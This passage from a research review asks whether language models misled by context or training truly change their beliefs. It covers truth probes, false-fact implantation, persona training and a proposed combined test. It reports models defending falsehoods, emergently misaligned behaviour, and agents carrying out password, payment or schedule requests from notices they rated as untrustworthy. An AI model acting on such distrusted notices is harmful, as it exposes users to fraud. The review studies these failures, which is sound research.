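They then paired claims with similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model's judgement of each claim three times. On average, confidence in the less stable claims moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was clearly positive in only 11 and clearly negative in one. Probe readings therefore contain a little information about how a model will react to pressure.

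### Can a probe reading count as a belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann raise a more basic objection. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, so even a probe that handles negation perfectly may have learned to detect what most people believe or what textbooks assert.

Requiring the readings to be logically consistent doesn't solve this. If x is a statement and C means that it is commonly believed, then

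Pr(x and C) + Pr(not x or not C) = 1

for any probability function. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would therefore pass the same test as a probe for truth.

When a conversation reverses a probe's output, some of these alternatives become less plausible. A conversation about chakras doesn't change what textbooks say about them, so the output of a probe that tracks textbooks should hardly change, unless the conversation also misled the model about textbooks. The more plausible alternatives are properties a conversation can easily change, such as what the current speaker believes.

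Even an accurate probe might not be measuring a belief, because the model might not use the information the probe finds. Levinstein and Herrmann cite three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: a pattern of activations represents a property only if the pattern carries information about that property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. The last condition matters most for a misled model, because a probe that researchers keep refitting until it recovers the truth in every context can no longer register a false belief.

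Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether models have beliefs. They consider the question largely empirical, and keeping track of what is true might help a model predict text. Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four criteria for treating a representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use.

Testing those criteria seems to be the best reply to their objection. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) found that large models did well on accuracy and that steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Probes trained on varied data gave consistent directions across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. They conclude that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, including one that defines beliefs by what they do.

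This reply is more convincing when the model reads ordinary statements than when context misleads it. A misleading context might stop the model from using a direction it normally uses, so researchers would have to test the criteria again with that context in place.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods that look inside models are too fragile to answer such questions, and that interpretability should be grounded in behaviour. The effect of random characters on Schouten's probes shows that fragility is a real problem. But behaviour can be ambiguous too, since a misled answer may reflect either a changed belief or a biased report.

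### Checks on a reversed reading

A study needs to report the old probe's readings on unrelated facts in the same context. It should compare the scores of true and false statements rather than rely on absolute scores, which can shift for reasons unrelated to belief. Sturgeon and colleagues applied a probe trained on plain text to statements in a chat format. The probe separated true from false almost as well as one trained on the chat format, because the direction was the same and only the overall level of the scores had changed.

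The study also needs a probe refitted in context. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting refitted probes beside a single frozen direction, and warns that a below-chance reading alone doesn't show that the truth was lost. If the probe is refitted on unrelated facts, the possible explanations for a reversal predict the following results.

| Explanation | Old probe on unrelated facts | Refitted probe on disputed claims |
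|---|---|---|
| The disputed claims moved along a stable direction | Normal | Reversed |
| The direction rotated past 90° for every subject | Reversed | Normal |
| The direction rotated past 90° for the disputed subject only | Normal | Reversed |
| The probe tracks the expected answer | Normal | Reversed |

These two checks can identify a general rotation, but they can't distinguish between the other three explanations. Adding forced wrong answers to both probes' training data helps rule out the expected answer as an explanation.

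A causal intervention can help detect a rotation confined to one subject. Pushing a claim about chakras towards the "true" side of the old direction should make the model more likely to endorse the claim if the direction is stable, and less likely if it has rotated by 120° for that subject. The effect of Lampinen and colleagues' intervention did reverse after the chakra script, but they used a direction for answering yes rather than one for truth.

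Finally, a refitted probe needs labels, so researchers have to choose whether to label statements by truth in the world or by truth according to the context. Dies and colleagues used truth in the world, so they didn't count "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific" as true. Schouten and colleagues had only the text to go by for the unseen pictures. If a probe trained on truth according to the context scores a planted claim as true, the model may only have understood the document. The same score from a probe trained on truth in the world is evidence of belief change.

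Unrelated facts can't separate truth in the context from truth in the world, because the context doesn't contradict them. The training data therefore also need statements whose truth differs between the two, such as claims from a story that the model treats as fiction. Researchers should choose the labels before seeing any probe readings, since otherwise they could pick whichever probe supports the conclusion they prefer.

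## Whether a changed answer carries into defence, reasoning and action

If Mike really believes that the robber took a screwdriver, he should stand by his statement when a detective doubts it, and be surprised to learn that the shop is missing a hammer instead. A model's false belief should also affect more than the answer that revealed it. Results from truth probes have several possible explanations, so researchers have tested whether a model keeps its false answer when challenged, uses it when reasoning about other questions and acts on it.

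### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed three tests of how deeply a model believes a false fact: whether the fact affects related tasks, whether it withstands scrutiny, and whether the model's internal representation of it resembles those of true statements. They tried 24 false facts, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, including the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

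For the first test, they had the model write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that believed the false temperature should recommend stricter safety rules and expect ovens to wear out sooner. For the second test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the false fact for four turns.

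One way Slocum and colleagues introduced false facts to a model was through a system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. The model then relied on all but the most absurd false facts in tasks and reasoning. A standard truth probe also tended to score the false facts as true and the real ones as false. But the model often abandoned the false facts under scrutiny, and the researchers concluded that its underlying belief had not changed.

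A control experiment supports the researchers' claim. They told a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It gave the false answer to open questions but dropped it when told to examine its own reasoning. The model dropped facts from a persuasive prompt in much the same way.

Neither test shows whether the model believed the prompt before the challenge. The model could also have given up a sincere belief, as it can after any warning, and the four-turn debate gives it new reasons to return to the truth.

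The stricter of their two probes is better evidence for report bias. The standard probe's training included no forced wrong answers, so it may have tracked the answer the prompt called for. The stricter probe, on Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on true and false implanted facts labelled by their actual truth, then tested on subjects left out of training. It still identified most of the false facts as false. Slocum and colleagues caution that a model might represent a false fact differently from true ones without disbelieving it.

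Facts implanted by training on 40,000 synthetic documents usually survived the challenges, though not in every setting. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found an even larger gap between answers and decisions. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", after which the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. They then tested the models in a guessing game with eight city cards. Each model answered seven yes/no questions about whether the capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule chose the card that best fitted the answers. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often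 than for models trained on the true capitals.

The rule can correct one wrong answer in seven, which hides some of the effect. But even on a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training. In the direct tests, models completed sentences much like their training sentences, so these tests may partly have measured memory for the wording.

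A model could also answer correctly but choose wrongly later. With half as much false training, the smallest model still preferred the true capital for some countries, but those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one. These models learned the falsehoods in training, so the figures may not apply to models misled by context. However, they show that a model's answer to one direct question, right or wrong, can be a poor guide to its later decisions.

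### Two kinds of false statement

Sturgeon and colleagues applied similar tests to models playing historical figures. Historical figures are useful because it is fairly clear what they would have accepted, and many of their beliefs are now known to be false. The researchers sorted statements by whether they are true today and whether the character would have accepted them. These are their examples for Charles Darwin in about 1882:

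| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | An invisible aether carries light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false statement. On its own, a higher probe score for the aether claim after the prompt might mean that the extra text had raised every score. Comparing it with the score for natural selection would not help much, because natural selection is true and the aether claim is false. The aether claim and the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth are both false, so if the prompt changes their scores by different amounts, it must be affecting something other than truth. The most obvious candidate is Darwin's endorsement.

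Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference the protection gap:

gap = (change for accepted falsehoods) − (change for rejected falsehoods)

Suppose a role prompt lowers the score of the aether claim by 1 and the score of the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth by 2. The gap is then +1, although neither claim has moved towards "true". A positive gap can therefore occur just because the prompt lowered the score of the accepted falsehood less than the score of the other claim.

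They tested 15 characters on Llama 3.3 70B, with 120 statements of each kind per character. Two of their methods changed only the context. The first was a system prompt describing the character's identity, era, style and knowledge. The second was up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life that didn't name the character.

The gap was 0.86 with the system prompt and 0.46 with 32 biographical answers, in the probe's units. It was positive for all 15 characters both times, but the accepted falsehoods stayed close to the rejected ones and did not move into the range of true statements. The system prompt had clearly worked, since a judge model rated every reply to identity questions as in character. With the biographical answers, it rated only 50.4% of replies that way, so the gap may be smaller partly because the model took on the role less consistently.

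The breakdown by type of statement is less reliable. It suggests that a system prompt lowered the scores of accepted truths more than those of accepted falsehoods (by 1.61 and 0.91), which would bring Darwin's errors closer in score to the accepted truths. But these figures come from layer 30, where a probe trained on plain text could not tell true statements from false ones in a chat format. The main results come from layer 56, where the probe did distinguish them in that format.

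In some control experiments, also at layer 30, biographical answers about the other characters produced a gap of 0.67, compared with 0.88 for answers about the right character. If that holds at deeper layers, much of the effect in Llama comes from a general historical setting rather than a particular person's beliefs. In the smaller Qwen3 8B, only the right character's biography produced a positive gap.

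### Asking Darwin whether he is sure

In the challenge test, the researchers inserted a false claim as the model's earlier reply. The user then answered, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the tested model's next reply defended the claim.

Sturgeon and colleagues give the most detailed results for models that were trained on 300 answers in character and also kept the system prompt. These models defended only 14.2% of the falsehoods they had accepted. One, trained to answer as Darwin, replied "I confess I am no physicist" when challenged about the aether and withdrew the claim. Models that had only a system prompt or biographical answers in context defended a smaller share.

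The same trained models defended 64.9% of accepted truths against the same challenge, so their modern knowledge was still affecting their answers. Giving up a claim when challenged might be part of the role, since the prompt described Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. But a modest character from 1882 would have no reason to defend claims that later proved true so much more often than claims that later proved false.

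The character's views mattered too, because the models defended only 0.5% of the rejected falsehoods. The challenge itself may also have led the models to retrieve facts they hadn't used before, as the modified test may do for misled witnesses.

A second test avoided this by leaving the claim undisputed and asking a question whose answer depended on it. The trained models reasoned from the accepted falsehoods only 34.5% of the time. Together, the two tests suggest that these models mostly played the character without taking on its false beliefs. The weaker defences under prompting alone suggest the same.

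### When probes and behaviour disagree

The fourth method, Open Character Training, does more than ordinary training on answers. It teaches a model a written account of the character's worldview, trains it to prefer replies in character, and then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

| Method | Changes the weights | Protection gap | Accepted falsehoods defended |
|---|---|---|---|
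| System prompt | No | 0.86 | Below 14.2% |
| Biographical answers | No | 0.46 | Below 14.2% |
| Training on answers in character | Yes | 0.93 | 14.2% |
| Open Character Training | Yes | 0.56 | 62.3% |

Open Character Training produced the most defence but not the largest gap, partly because it rotated the truth direction, which then had an average cosine of only 0.40 with the original. The method with the largest gap produced little defence. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one, Open Character Training's gap was 0.04 with the original probe and 0.20 with a probe refitted to each trained model, which is still small for models that defended most of their false claims.

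The disagreement was sharper in models with emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave more broadly. The misaligned version of Llama defended 56% of the false claims in a varied set. The two measures agreed on false claims about historical atrocities, for which its probe scores rose by 0.28 on the same scale. It also defended false statements about ordinary facts at a high rate, but the probe scores for those rose by only 0.01.

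The model defended only 35% of true statements, so this wasn't a general refusal to back down. Still, a model can evidently defend a claim without representing it as any truer than before. Across 13 subjects, the rate of defence had only an uncertain relationship with the change in probe scores, and the rate of reasoning from the claim had none.

The measures agreed somewhat better for individual statements in the models trained on answers given in character. These models defended about 7% of accepted falsehoods whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. These scores also came from layer 30, so the relationship needs to be confirmed at a layer where the probe works in chat.

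### From stated views to tool choices

To compare models' words with their actions, Geng and colleagues asked models for their view on a question, then gave them a task in which the choice of tool implied a view. For example, a model that supports veganism might choose a vegan restaurant. They repeated both measurements after the model had debated another model, received persuasive messages from one, read long texts or done research. The table shows how often the stated view and the action changed.

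| Model | Debate: views / actions | Persuasion: views / actions | Reading: views / actions | Research: views / actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |

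These models are all well behind the current frontier. The large changes in action after debate count against the idea that debate affects only what a model says, but they don't show that the actions followed from the new views. GPT-5's rates of changed views and changed actions after debate add up to 95.3%, so even if both rates cover the same questions, the views could have changed on one set and the actions on another. After persuasion the rates add up to 116%, so at least 16% of the cases must have involved both changes. A count of the questions on which both changed in the same direction would be more informative than either total.

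After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions much more often than its stated views. That would be surprising if its actions simply reflected its views, but some actions may have changed by chance. GPT-5's results give a rough idea of how many. After research, 1.7% of its views and 9.9% of its actions changed, so chance might account for up to about ten percentage points of the changes in action on those questions. Repeating each task with no new context would directly measure how often actions change by chance.

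Views and actions also seem to respond partly to different things. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its views when the other model relied on information and 60.8% when it appealed to values, but its actions changed at nearly the same rate with both techniques (43.3% and 40.0%). Across GPT-5 and Claude, the persuasion technique clearly affected stated views but had no detectable effect on actions. Views changed mostly in the first few rounds, while changes in action continued to build up over ten rounds.

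### Questions without a correct answer

For debate and persuasion, Geng and colleagues used moral dilemmas and requests that one model would answer and another would refuse on safety grounds. For reading and research, they used political survey questions about subjects such as gun control and abortion. These questions suit a study of whether a model's views are stable, but they make it hard to tell belief change from report bias.

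When researchers plant a falsehood, they know the right answer and can check whether the model still has it. They cannot do this with a moral dilemma, where a model that changes its mind after a good argument may have improved its view, and where there are no agreed labels for training a truth probe. Safety requests add another problem, because a model can change its policy on answering them without changing any belief about the world.

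A model that is nearly indifferent may also switch sides after a slight nudge. Geng and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring views on a scale from 0 to 100. After debate, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points from its starting position. That shift is too large to be explained by near-indifference, but it is still a change in a stated view.

The actions could also be role-play. In the debates, the researchers assigned each model a side to defend. A model that has spent ten rounds playing an advocate for veganism may choose the vegan restaurant because the character would. A tool call is more text in the same conversation, so we would expect a model playing a role to stay in it when it acts as well as when it answers.

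Reading is a cleaner test because nobody assigned the models a side. Their stated views moved towards the politics of the texts they read, and 10.1% of GPT-5's actions and 17.8% of Claude's changed. To find the cause of the change in views, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most relevant to each survey question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its view in 90% of cases, whether it read the full text or a version without the 200 most relevant sentences. That is hard to explain if the model was weighing specific arguments about gun control or abortion. It may have picked up the text's general outlook, which could have changed its beliefs about many subjects or only the character it was playing.

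### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

Factual claims avoid some of these problems. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models distorted versions of news stories, along with fabricated evidence that other models had revised until it looked credible. GPT-5's average rating of the subtlest false claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91 out of 5. In 29% of cases across the models tested, the evidence also shifted later advice from a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, to a riskier one, such as acting immediately.

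The false claims therefore affected more than the ratings. But models could not easily refute this evidence from what they had learned in training, so accepting it may often have been reasonable. A model that interpreted its task as advising from the supplied evidence would also have changed its recommendations, whether or not it believed the evidence.

Models can even act on claims they rate low in credibility. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices asking for passwords, payments or schedule changes, and matched each with a genuine notice. A model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or lower as distrust. A user then asked the model to do what the notice requested, using simulated tools.

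| Model | Acted on distrusted false notices | Acted on all false notices | Acted on false notices without rating them first | Acted on genuine notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 75% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73% | 83% | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67% | 72% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27% | 29% | 48% | 89% |

If the ratings are sincere, many of these actions are the practical equivalent of report bias, because the model does what the user wants without accepting the claim behind it. Two further experiments support this, since the user's request influenced the models much more than the notice's credibility did. When the user forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, without requesting the action, the rate of acting on distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%. When Kanaan and colleagues added obvious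 signs of a scam, the average rating fell by almost a full point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points.

An action also depends on what is at stake. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every false request for a password or payment. It gave false notices about schedules and other logistics an average rating of only 1.7, but acted on 48% of them. A person who doubts that a meeting has moved might still go to the new room, because missing the meeting would be worse than a wasted walk. The researchers also counted an action the same way whether or not the model warned the user about the notice.

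Asking for a rating also changed the result, making harmful actions 15 points less common on average. Researchers who want to compare a model's stated belief with its action should therefore measure each in a separate copy of the same conversation.

Models can act against correct information even when nobody has misled them. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then tried to walk through it.

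To measure such failures more generally, they compared the model's action a with the best available action a′:

R = max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

Here g is the value the model seems to place on the result of an action in state s, and E averages over the states that a probe suggests the model considers possible. An R of 0 means the action fits the model's apparent beliefs and preferences. On steps where the probes identified the state correctly, R averaged 0.51 when the model had to act at once and 0.29 after it had reasoned. These figures are rough because the researchers inferred g from the model's own choices, and the inferred g predicted only 29% of new choices before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing. The three collisions are clearer evidence that a mistaken action need not come from a mistaken belief.

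### False claims that an agent can check

An agent with tools can often check a claim before acting on it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), a user tells an agent that nothing else depends on a record, and a search result can show whether that is true. Across 27 agents, when the user made this claim, the agents went ahead in 95% of runs where it was true and in 28% to 29% of runs where it was false. When the user said nothing about dependencies, the agents went ahead in 83% of runs where nothing depended on the record and in 67% to 69% of runs where something did.

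Stating the false claim thus made the agents less likely to act as if it were true. It apparently alerted them to something worth checking, since they opened the dependent records roughly three times as often when the claim was stated. The newest models opened these records in most runs where the search result gave only a count, and they never acted on a false claim.

This makes it risky to apply the high rates of harmful action in older models to current agents. It also affects what we can infer about belief from an action. An agent that checks a claim and then refuses to act may have believed the user until it saw the record, while one that acts without checking may have believed the claim or simply followed the request. The most informative case would be an agent that sees the contradictory record and still relies on the false claim in a task where nobody has asked it to.

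## A combined test for a language model, worked through with numbers

An agent that acts on a false claim may believe it, may only be following instructions, or may be unable to retrieve the right answer. No single experiment on people or models distinguishes all three, but each design rules something out.

| Design | What stays the same | What a clear result rules out | What it leaves open | Needs access to internals? |
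|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question with and without the false claim | Question and options | An error the model would have made anyway | Why the answer changed | No |
| Delete the false text and ask again | Weights | Overwriting of parametric knowledge | What happened while the text was there | No |
| Modified test | False text | Loss of the original, if the original still wins | Whether the model believes the suggestion | No, but probabilities help |
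| Separate true/false questions | False text | Errors that come from having to pick one answer | Deference to the source | No |
| Different source or audience | Content of the claim | Strategic approval-seeking, if the error persists in private | A habit of agreeing | No |
| Opposition instruction or retraction | False text | Trust in the source as the only cause, if the error persists | Whether the model had believed the claim, if the error disappears | No |
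| Truth probe with controls | False text | A general rotation or simple obedience | Whether the model uses what the probe reads | Yes |
| Causal intervention | Prompt | A reading that has no influence on the answer | Whether the direction encodes truth or the preferred answer | Yes |
| Downstream use | False text | A change confined to one answer | Role-play and obedience | No |

Together, these designs test whether a misled model can still reach the original information and whether it treats the suggested answer as true. Mike's case shows that both can happen at once. The modified test measures only the first, so a full test also needs the other designs.

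### The modified test with probabilities

A question in *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) suits the modified test. It asks for the basic minimum wage in Nebraska on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25. A false sentence puts it at $5.15, the rate a year later. The other amounts on the list, $5.85 and $13.50, don't appear in the sentence. So $4.25 is the original item, $5.15 is the suggested item, and $5.85 can serve as the new item.

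Suppose two models choose among these three amounts with the invented probabilities below. The last column excludes the suggested amount and gives the original's share of the remaining probability, P(original) / [P(original) + P(new)].

| | $4.25 (original) | $5.15 (suggested) | $5.85 (new) | Original against new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, no false sentence | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 89% |
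| Model A, false sentence | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 83% |
| Model B, false sentence | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 50% |

An ordinary test can't distinguish the two models, because both favour $5.15 equally. But model A still gives $4.25 five times the probability of $5.85, compared with eight times before. If the sentence had only raised the probability of $5.15 and kept the ratio between the other two, the probabilities would have been about 0.21 for $4.25, 0.76 for $5.15 and 0.03 for $5.85, which is close to what model A gives. Model A has kept most of the information that favours the true wage, $4.25, over $5.85, which nobody mentioned.

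Model B no longer favours the true wage, $4.25, over $5.85, so whatever favoured it before no longer affects the answer. Because the weights haven't changed, the model still stores that information but has lost access to it.

Model A's 83% doesn't show that the model disbelieves the sentence. Suppose an ideal reasoner hears $5.15 from a source that, when wrong, is equally likely to name any wrong amount. The source would be just as likely to say $5.15 if the truth were $4.25 as if it were $5.85. By Bayes' rule, the odds between those two amounts stay at 8 to 1, however strongly the reasoner comes to believe $5.15. A change of belief can therefore have no effect on the modified choice, just as report bias can.

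A result of 50% can also have an innocent explanation if the false text includes an argument against the original. For example, the sentence "the rate was not $4.25, as many people think" gives the model a reason to treat $4.25 in particular as less likely. The false text should therefore name only the suggested item.

An average also doesn't show how the change is spread across questions. An average of 83% could come from a slight weakening on every question, or from no change on six questions in seven and complete loss on the seventh. Researchers should therefore look at the results question by question.

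### Four pitfalls

The percentages above come from rescaling: the model saw all three amounts, and the researcher dropped $5.15 afterwards. Taking $5.15 out of the prompt is a different test. The two tests agree only if removing an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged, and it may not. Song and colleagues found that a misleading statement affected how a speech model processed the options on a list. A model that reasons before it answers may also search further when its first answer isn't available, as Belli and colleagues suggested people do. If a model scored 50% by rescaling and 85% with $5.15 removed, it could still retrieve the original amount, but would fail to do so when the suggested amount was among the options. Researchers should therefore run both tests.

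The new item may also be implausible. A model that had lost the Nebraska figure but knew roughly what wages were in the 1990s would still choose $4.25 over $13.50. The new item should be about as probable as the suggested one before the false sentence appears, as $5.85 is in the example.

Items also need counterbalancing. McCloskey and Zaragoza could make a hammer the original for some people and the new item for others. Nebraska had only one minimum wage on that date, so the original has to stay fixed, but the other two items can be swapped. In half the runs, the false claim is $5.15 and the new item is $5.85, and in the other half they are reversed. The order of the options matters too. Wang and colleagues tested 200 questions with the options in three different orders. Of the questions that models answered correctly in the first order, they answered only 62% correctly in all three. Results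 also vary with the wording of the false claim. When Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) replaced their standard challenge with twelve others in *Knowledge After Collapse*, the share of answers that models gave up fell by 13 to 29 percentage points on average.

A large effect can look small on questions that a model answers with near certainty. In model B, the odds of $4.25 against $5.85 fell eightfold, from 8:1 to 1:1. If the starting probabilities had been 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the same eightfold fall would have moved the modified choice only from 99% to 92%, and the model's top choice would still have been $4.25. Researchers who study misled models will often face this problem, because they usually select questions that the models answer reliably. They can reduce it by comparing odds instead of percentages and by including some questions that the model answers less confidently.

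### The closest existing studies

We know of no study that gives a misled language model the modified test, though one may exist. The closest is by Wang and colleagues, who tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 main questions. Each question has a correct answer, a suggested wrong answer, two wrong answers that no context mentions, and an option to abstain. On questions that the models answered correctly without any context, a false sentence led them to choose the suggested answer 75.4% of the time. They kept the correct answer 17.9% of the time, abstained 6.4% of the time, and chose one of the unmentioned answers 0.3% of the time.

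When the models neither followed the suggestion nor abstained, they were therefore right about 98% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the other three answers. The models seem to have kept the information, but this covers only the cases in which the suggestion failed. The modified test is most useful for the other 75%, for which Wang and colleagues report only the model's top choice. Removing the suggested answer and asking again would turn their questions into a modified test.

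In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) used seven open models to score every option before and after a user argued for a wrong answer. Those scores could be used to calculate the rescaled version, but Shnaidman's main measure is how much more probable the user's answer became. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) uses the right kind of choice, comparing how well a model predicts a sentence from its training with how well it predicts a new one, but includes no misinformation.

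### The steps in order

The first step is to measure a baseline, which requires more than an empty context. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes four matched conditions: no added text, misleading text, text in the same style that supports the right answer, and irrelevant text of similar length. The irrelevant text measures the effect of adding any text. The correct text shows whether the model still accepts genuine corrections. Dutta and colleagues tested a remedy that asked the question again outside the conversation whenever a model changed its answer. It removed the few false answers that had persisted, but it also cut the number of genuine corrections the models accepted from 163 out of 200 to none.

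Dutta and colleagues also required a model to answer two wordings of each question correctly before they tried to mislead it. This rule excluded at least 79% of their 1,500 questions for each of eight small models. It protects against lucky guesses, but it tends to keep the questions on which ceiling effects are worst.

Every later step should start from its own copy of the misled conversation, because one test can influence the next. Dutta and colleagues saved each conversation at the point where the model first adopted the false answer, then branched from there. Two models had adopted it at similar rates (92.5% and 95.8%), but when asked again in the same conversation, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B gave the right answer every time and Llama 3.2 3B did so 8% of the time.

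The modified choice comes next, in both versions, with abstentions and other wrong answers counted separately. Abstentions need their own count because they don't show that the model believes the suggestion or has lost the original answer. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model got only 8% and 12% of questions right when the context contained a wrong fact, though they had answered the same questions correctly without context. Qwen mostly copied the wrong fact, whereas Llama abstained in 68% of cases. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), gpt-oss abandoned 67 of 468 correct answers under pressure from an insistent user, although it had complete evidence for them. It switched to the user's answer in only 19 of those 67 cases and abstained in 34.

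The researcher then asks separately whether $4.25, $5.15 and $5.85 are correct. The comparison between the original and the new item matters most, because a model that tends to answer no will reject both. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, asked models whether a false passage was misinformation. On simple facts that the models knew, Qwen2.5-3B answered yes 73% of the time and the larger Qwen2.5-7B only 14%. The smaller model may have been more inclined to answer yes about any passage. Asking the same question about true passages would test this.

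Separate questions can also reveal knowledge that a model doesn't use. Wang and colleagues gave models true statements about the wrong year, place or entity, such as Nebraska's minimum wage in 1998, and asked in a separate request whether each statement applied to the question. When a model had judged that a statement did not apply, it still chose the answer from that statement 20% of the time.

After the true/false questions, a researcher can give source instructions that ask for two answers, one from the document and one from what the model learned in training, much as Belli and colleagues gave people a blank for each source. A model that gets both right can still retrieve the original answer, but a failure is hard to interpret. After five models had adopted false answers, Dutta and colleagues told them to disregard earlier claims and use their own knowledge. Of 126 responses, 68 were correct,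 36 abstained or hedged, 20 repeated the false answer, and two gave another answer.

The researcher should also vary who makes the claim. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which the user supports one wrong answer and a document supports another, with each source appearing alone in some cases and both appearing in others. When only the user makes a claim, the document's answer could serve as the new item. How the claim is presented also matters. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, models gave the false answer in 70 of 167 cases when the conversation asserted it, and in 13 when the conversation quoted it as unverified.

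The position of the claim should stay fixed while the source changes. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a bare note did the most harm when it came after the answer options, while a note with an argument did the most harm when it came before the question. Naming a source increased errors, but which authority was named hardly mattered. Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong effect of credibility, so researchers shouldn't assume that a source's effect carries over from one set-up to another.

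An opposition instruction like Lindsay's lets the model rule out $5.15, which leaves $4.25 and $5.85, so its answer amounts to another modified test.

The next step is a retraction, which Shnaidman studied in the most detail. A user argued for a wrong answer three times and then withdrew the claim. Shnaidman tested seven models on two sets of questions, for 14 combinations in total. By a strict standard, the retraction restored the original pattern of answers in two of the 14, while deleting the conversation restored it in all 14. When the user instead asked the model to ignore the earlier preference, the wrong answer was still 30 percentage points more probable on average than at the start.

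Not all of that remainder is belief. The wrong answer was 17 points more probable after a neutral remark that some people mention it, and 7 points more probable after a remark that called it incorrect. The retraction therefore needs a control in which the text mentions $5.15 only to reject it. The conversations also contained the model's own replies, so some of the remainder may come from a tendency to repeat itself. *Position Matters More Than Channel* provides some evidence for this. When the prompt included the model's first answer, the model was less likely to give up a right answer or correct a wrong one.

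If the model's files are available, a truth probe can then score all three claims, with the refitted probe, forced wrong answers and unrelated facts as controls. Comparing the scores for $4.25 and $5.85 is an internal counterpart to the modified choice. The score for $5.15 is evidence about whether the model believes that figure.

The researcher should make the causal intervention before the model answers, with the false sentence still in the context. The researcher pushes the claim about $5.15 towards "false" and observes which answer replaces it. If $4.25 and $5.85 gain in proportion, the intervention has only weakened the suggestion. If $4.25 gains much more, the intervention has also restored access to the original. A random push of the same size shows how much of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model.

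The last step is a task that uses the answer without asking for it. For example, the model could calculate a 40-hour week's pay at Nebraska's minimum wage at the start of 1997. The total is $170 if it uses the original, $206 if it uses the suggestion and $234 if it uses the new item. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) used a similar idea on models that are now very old. It gave them a statement that water is highly toxic, then asked whether water is poisonous, whether people want to drink it when thirsty, and questions more remote from the statement. Accuracy fell on all three kinds of question.

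The test also needs to count totals that match none of the three amounts. To test models trained on false capitals, Tian and Rizoiu used a game in which some of a model's answers could favour the true capital and others the false one, and together these answers could select a third city. After this training, Gemma 2 9B chose the true capital 26 percentage points less often, but the false capital only 10 points more often.

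Existing benchmarks cover the early steps better than the later ones. Wang and colleagues use matched contexts and a separate judgement about each one, but include no retraction, internal reading or downstream task. Shnaidman covers retraction and infers the rest from option probabilities. Both keep the suggested answer among the options throughout. Dutta and colleagues track what happens after a model adopts a false answer but don't look inside the model. The experiments by Slocum and colleagues and by Sturgeon and colleagues cover the later steps better, since both combine probes, challenges and tasks that depend on the false claim.

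### What each explanation predicts

Access and belief can vary independently, which gives four basic patterns.

| Explanation | Original against new | Probe score for $5.15 | Answer after a retraction | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
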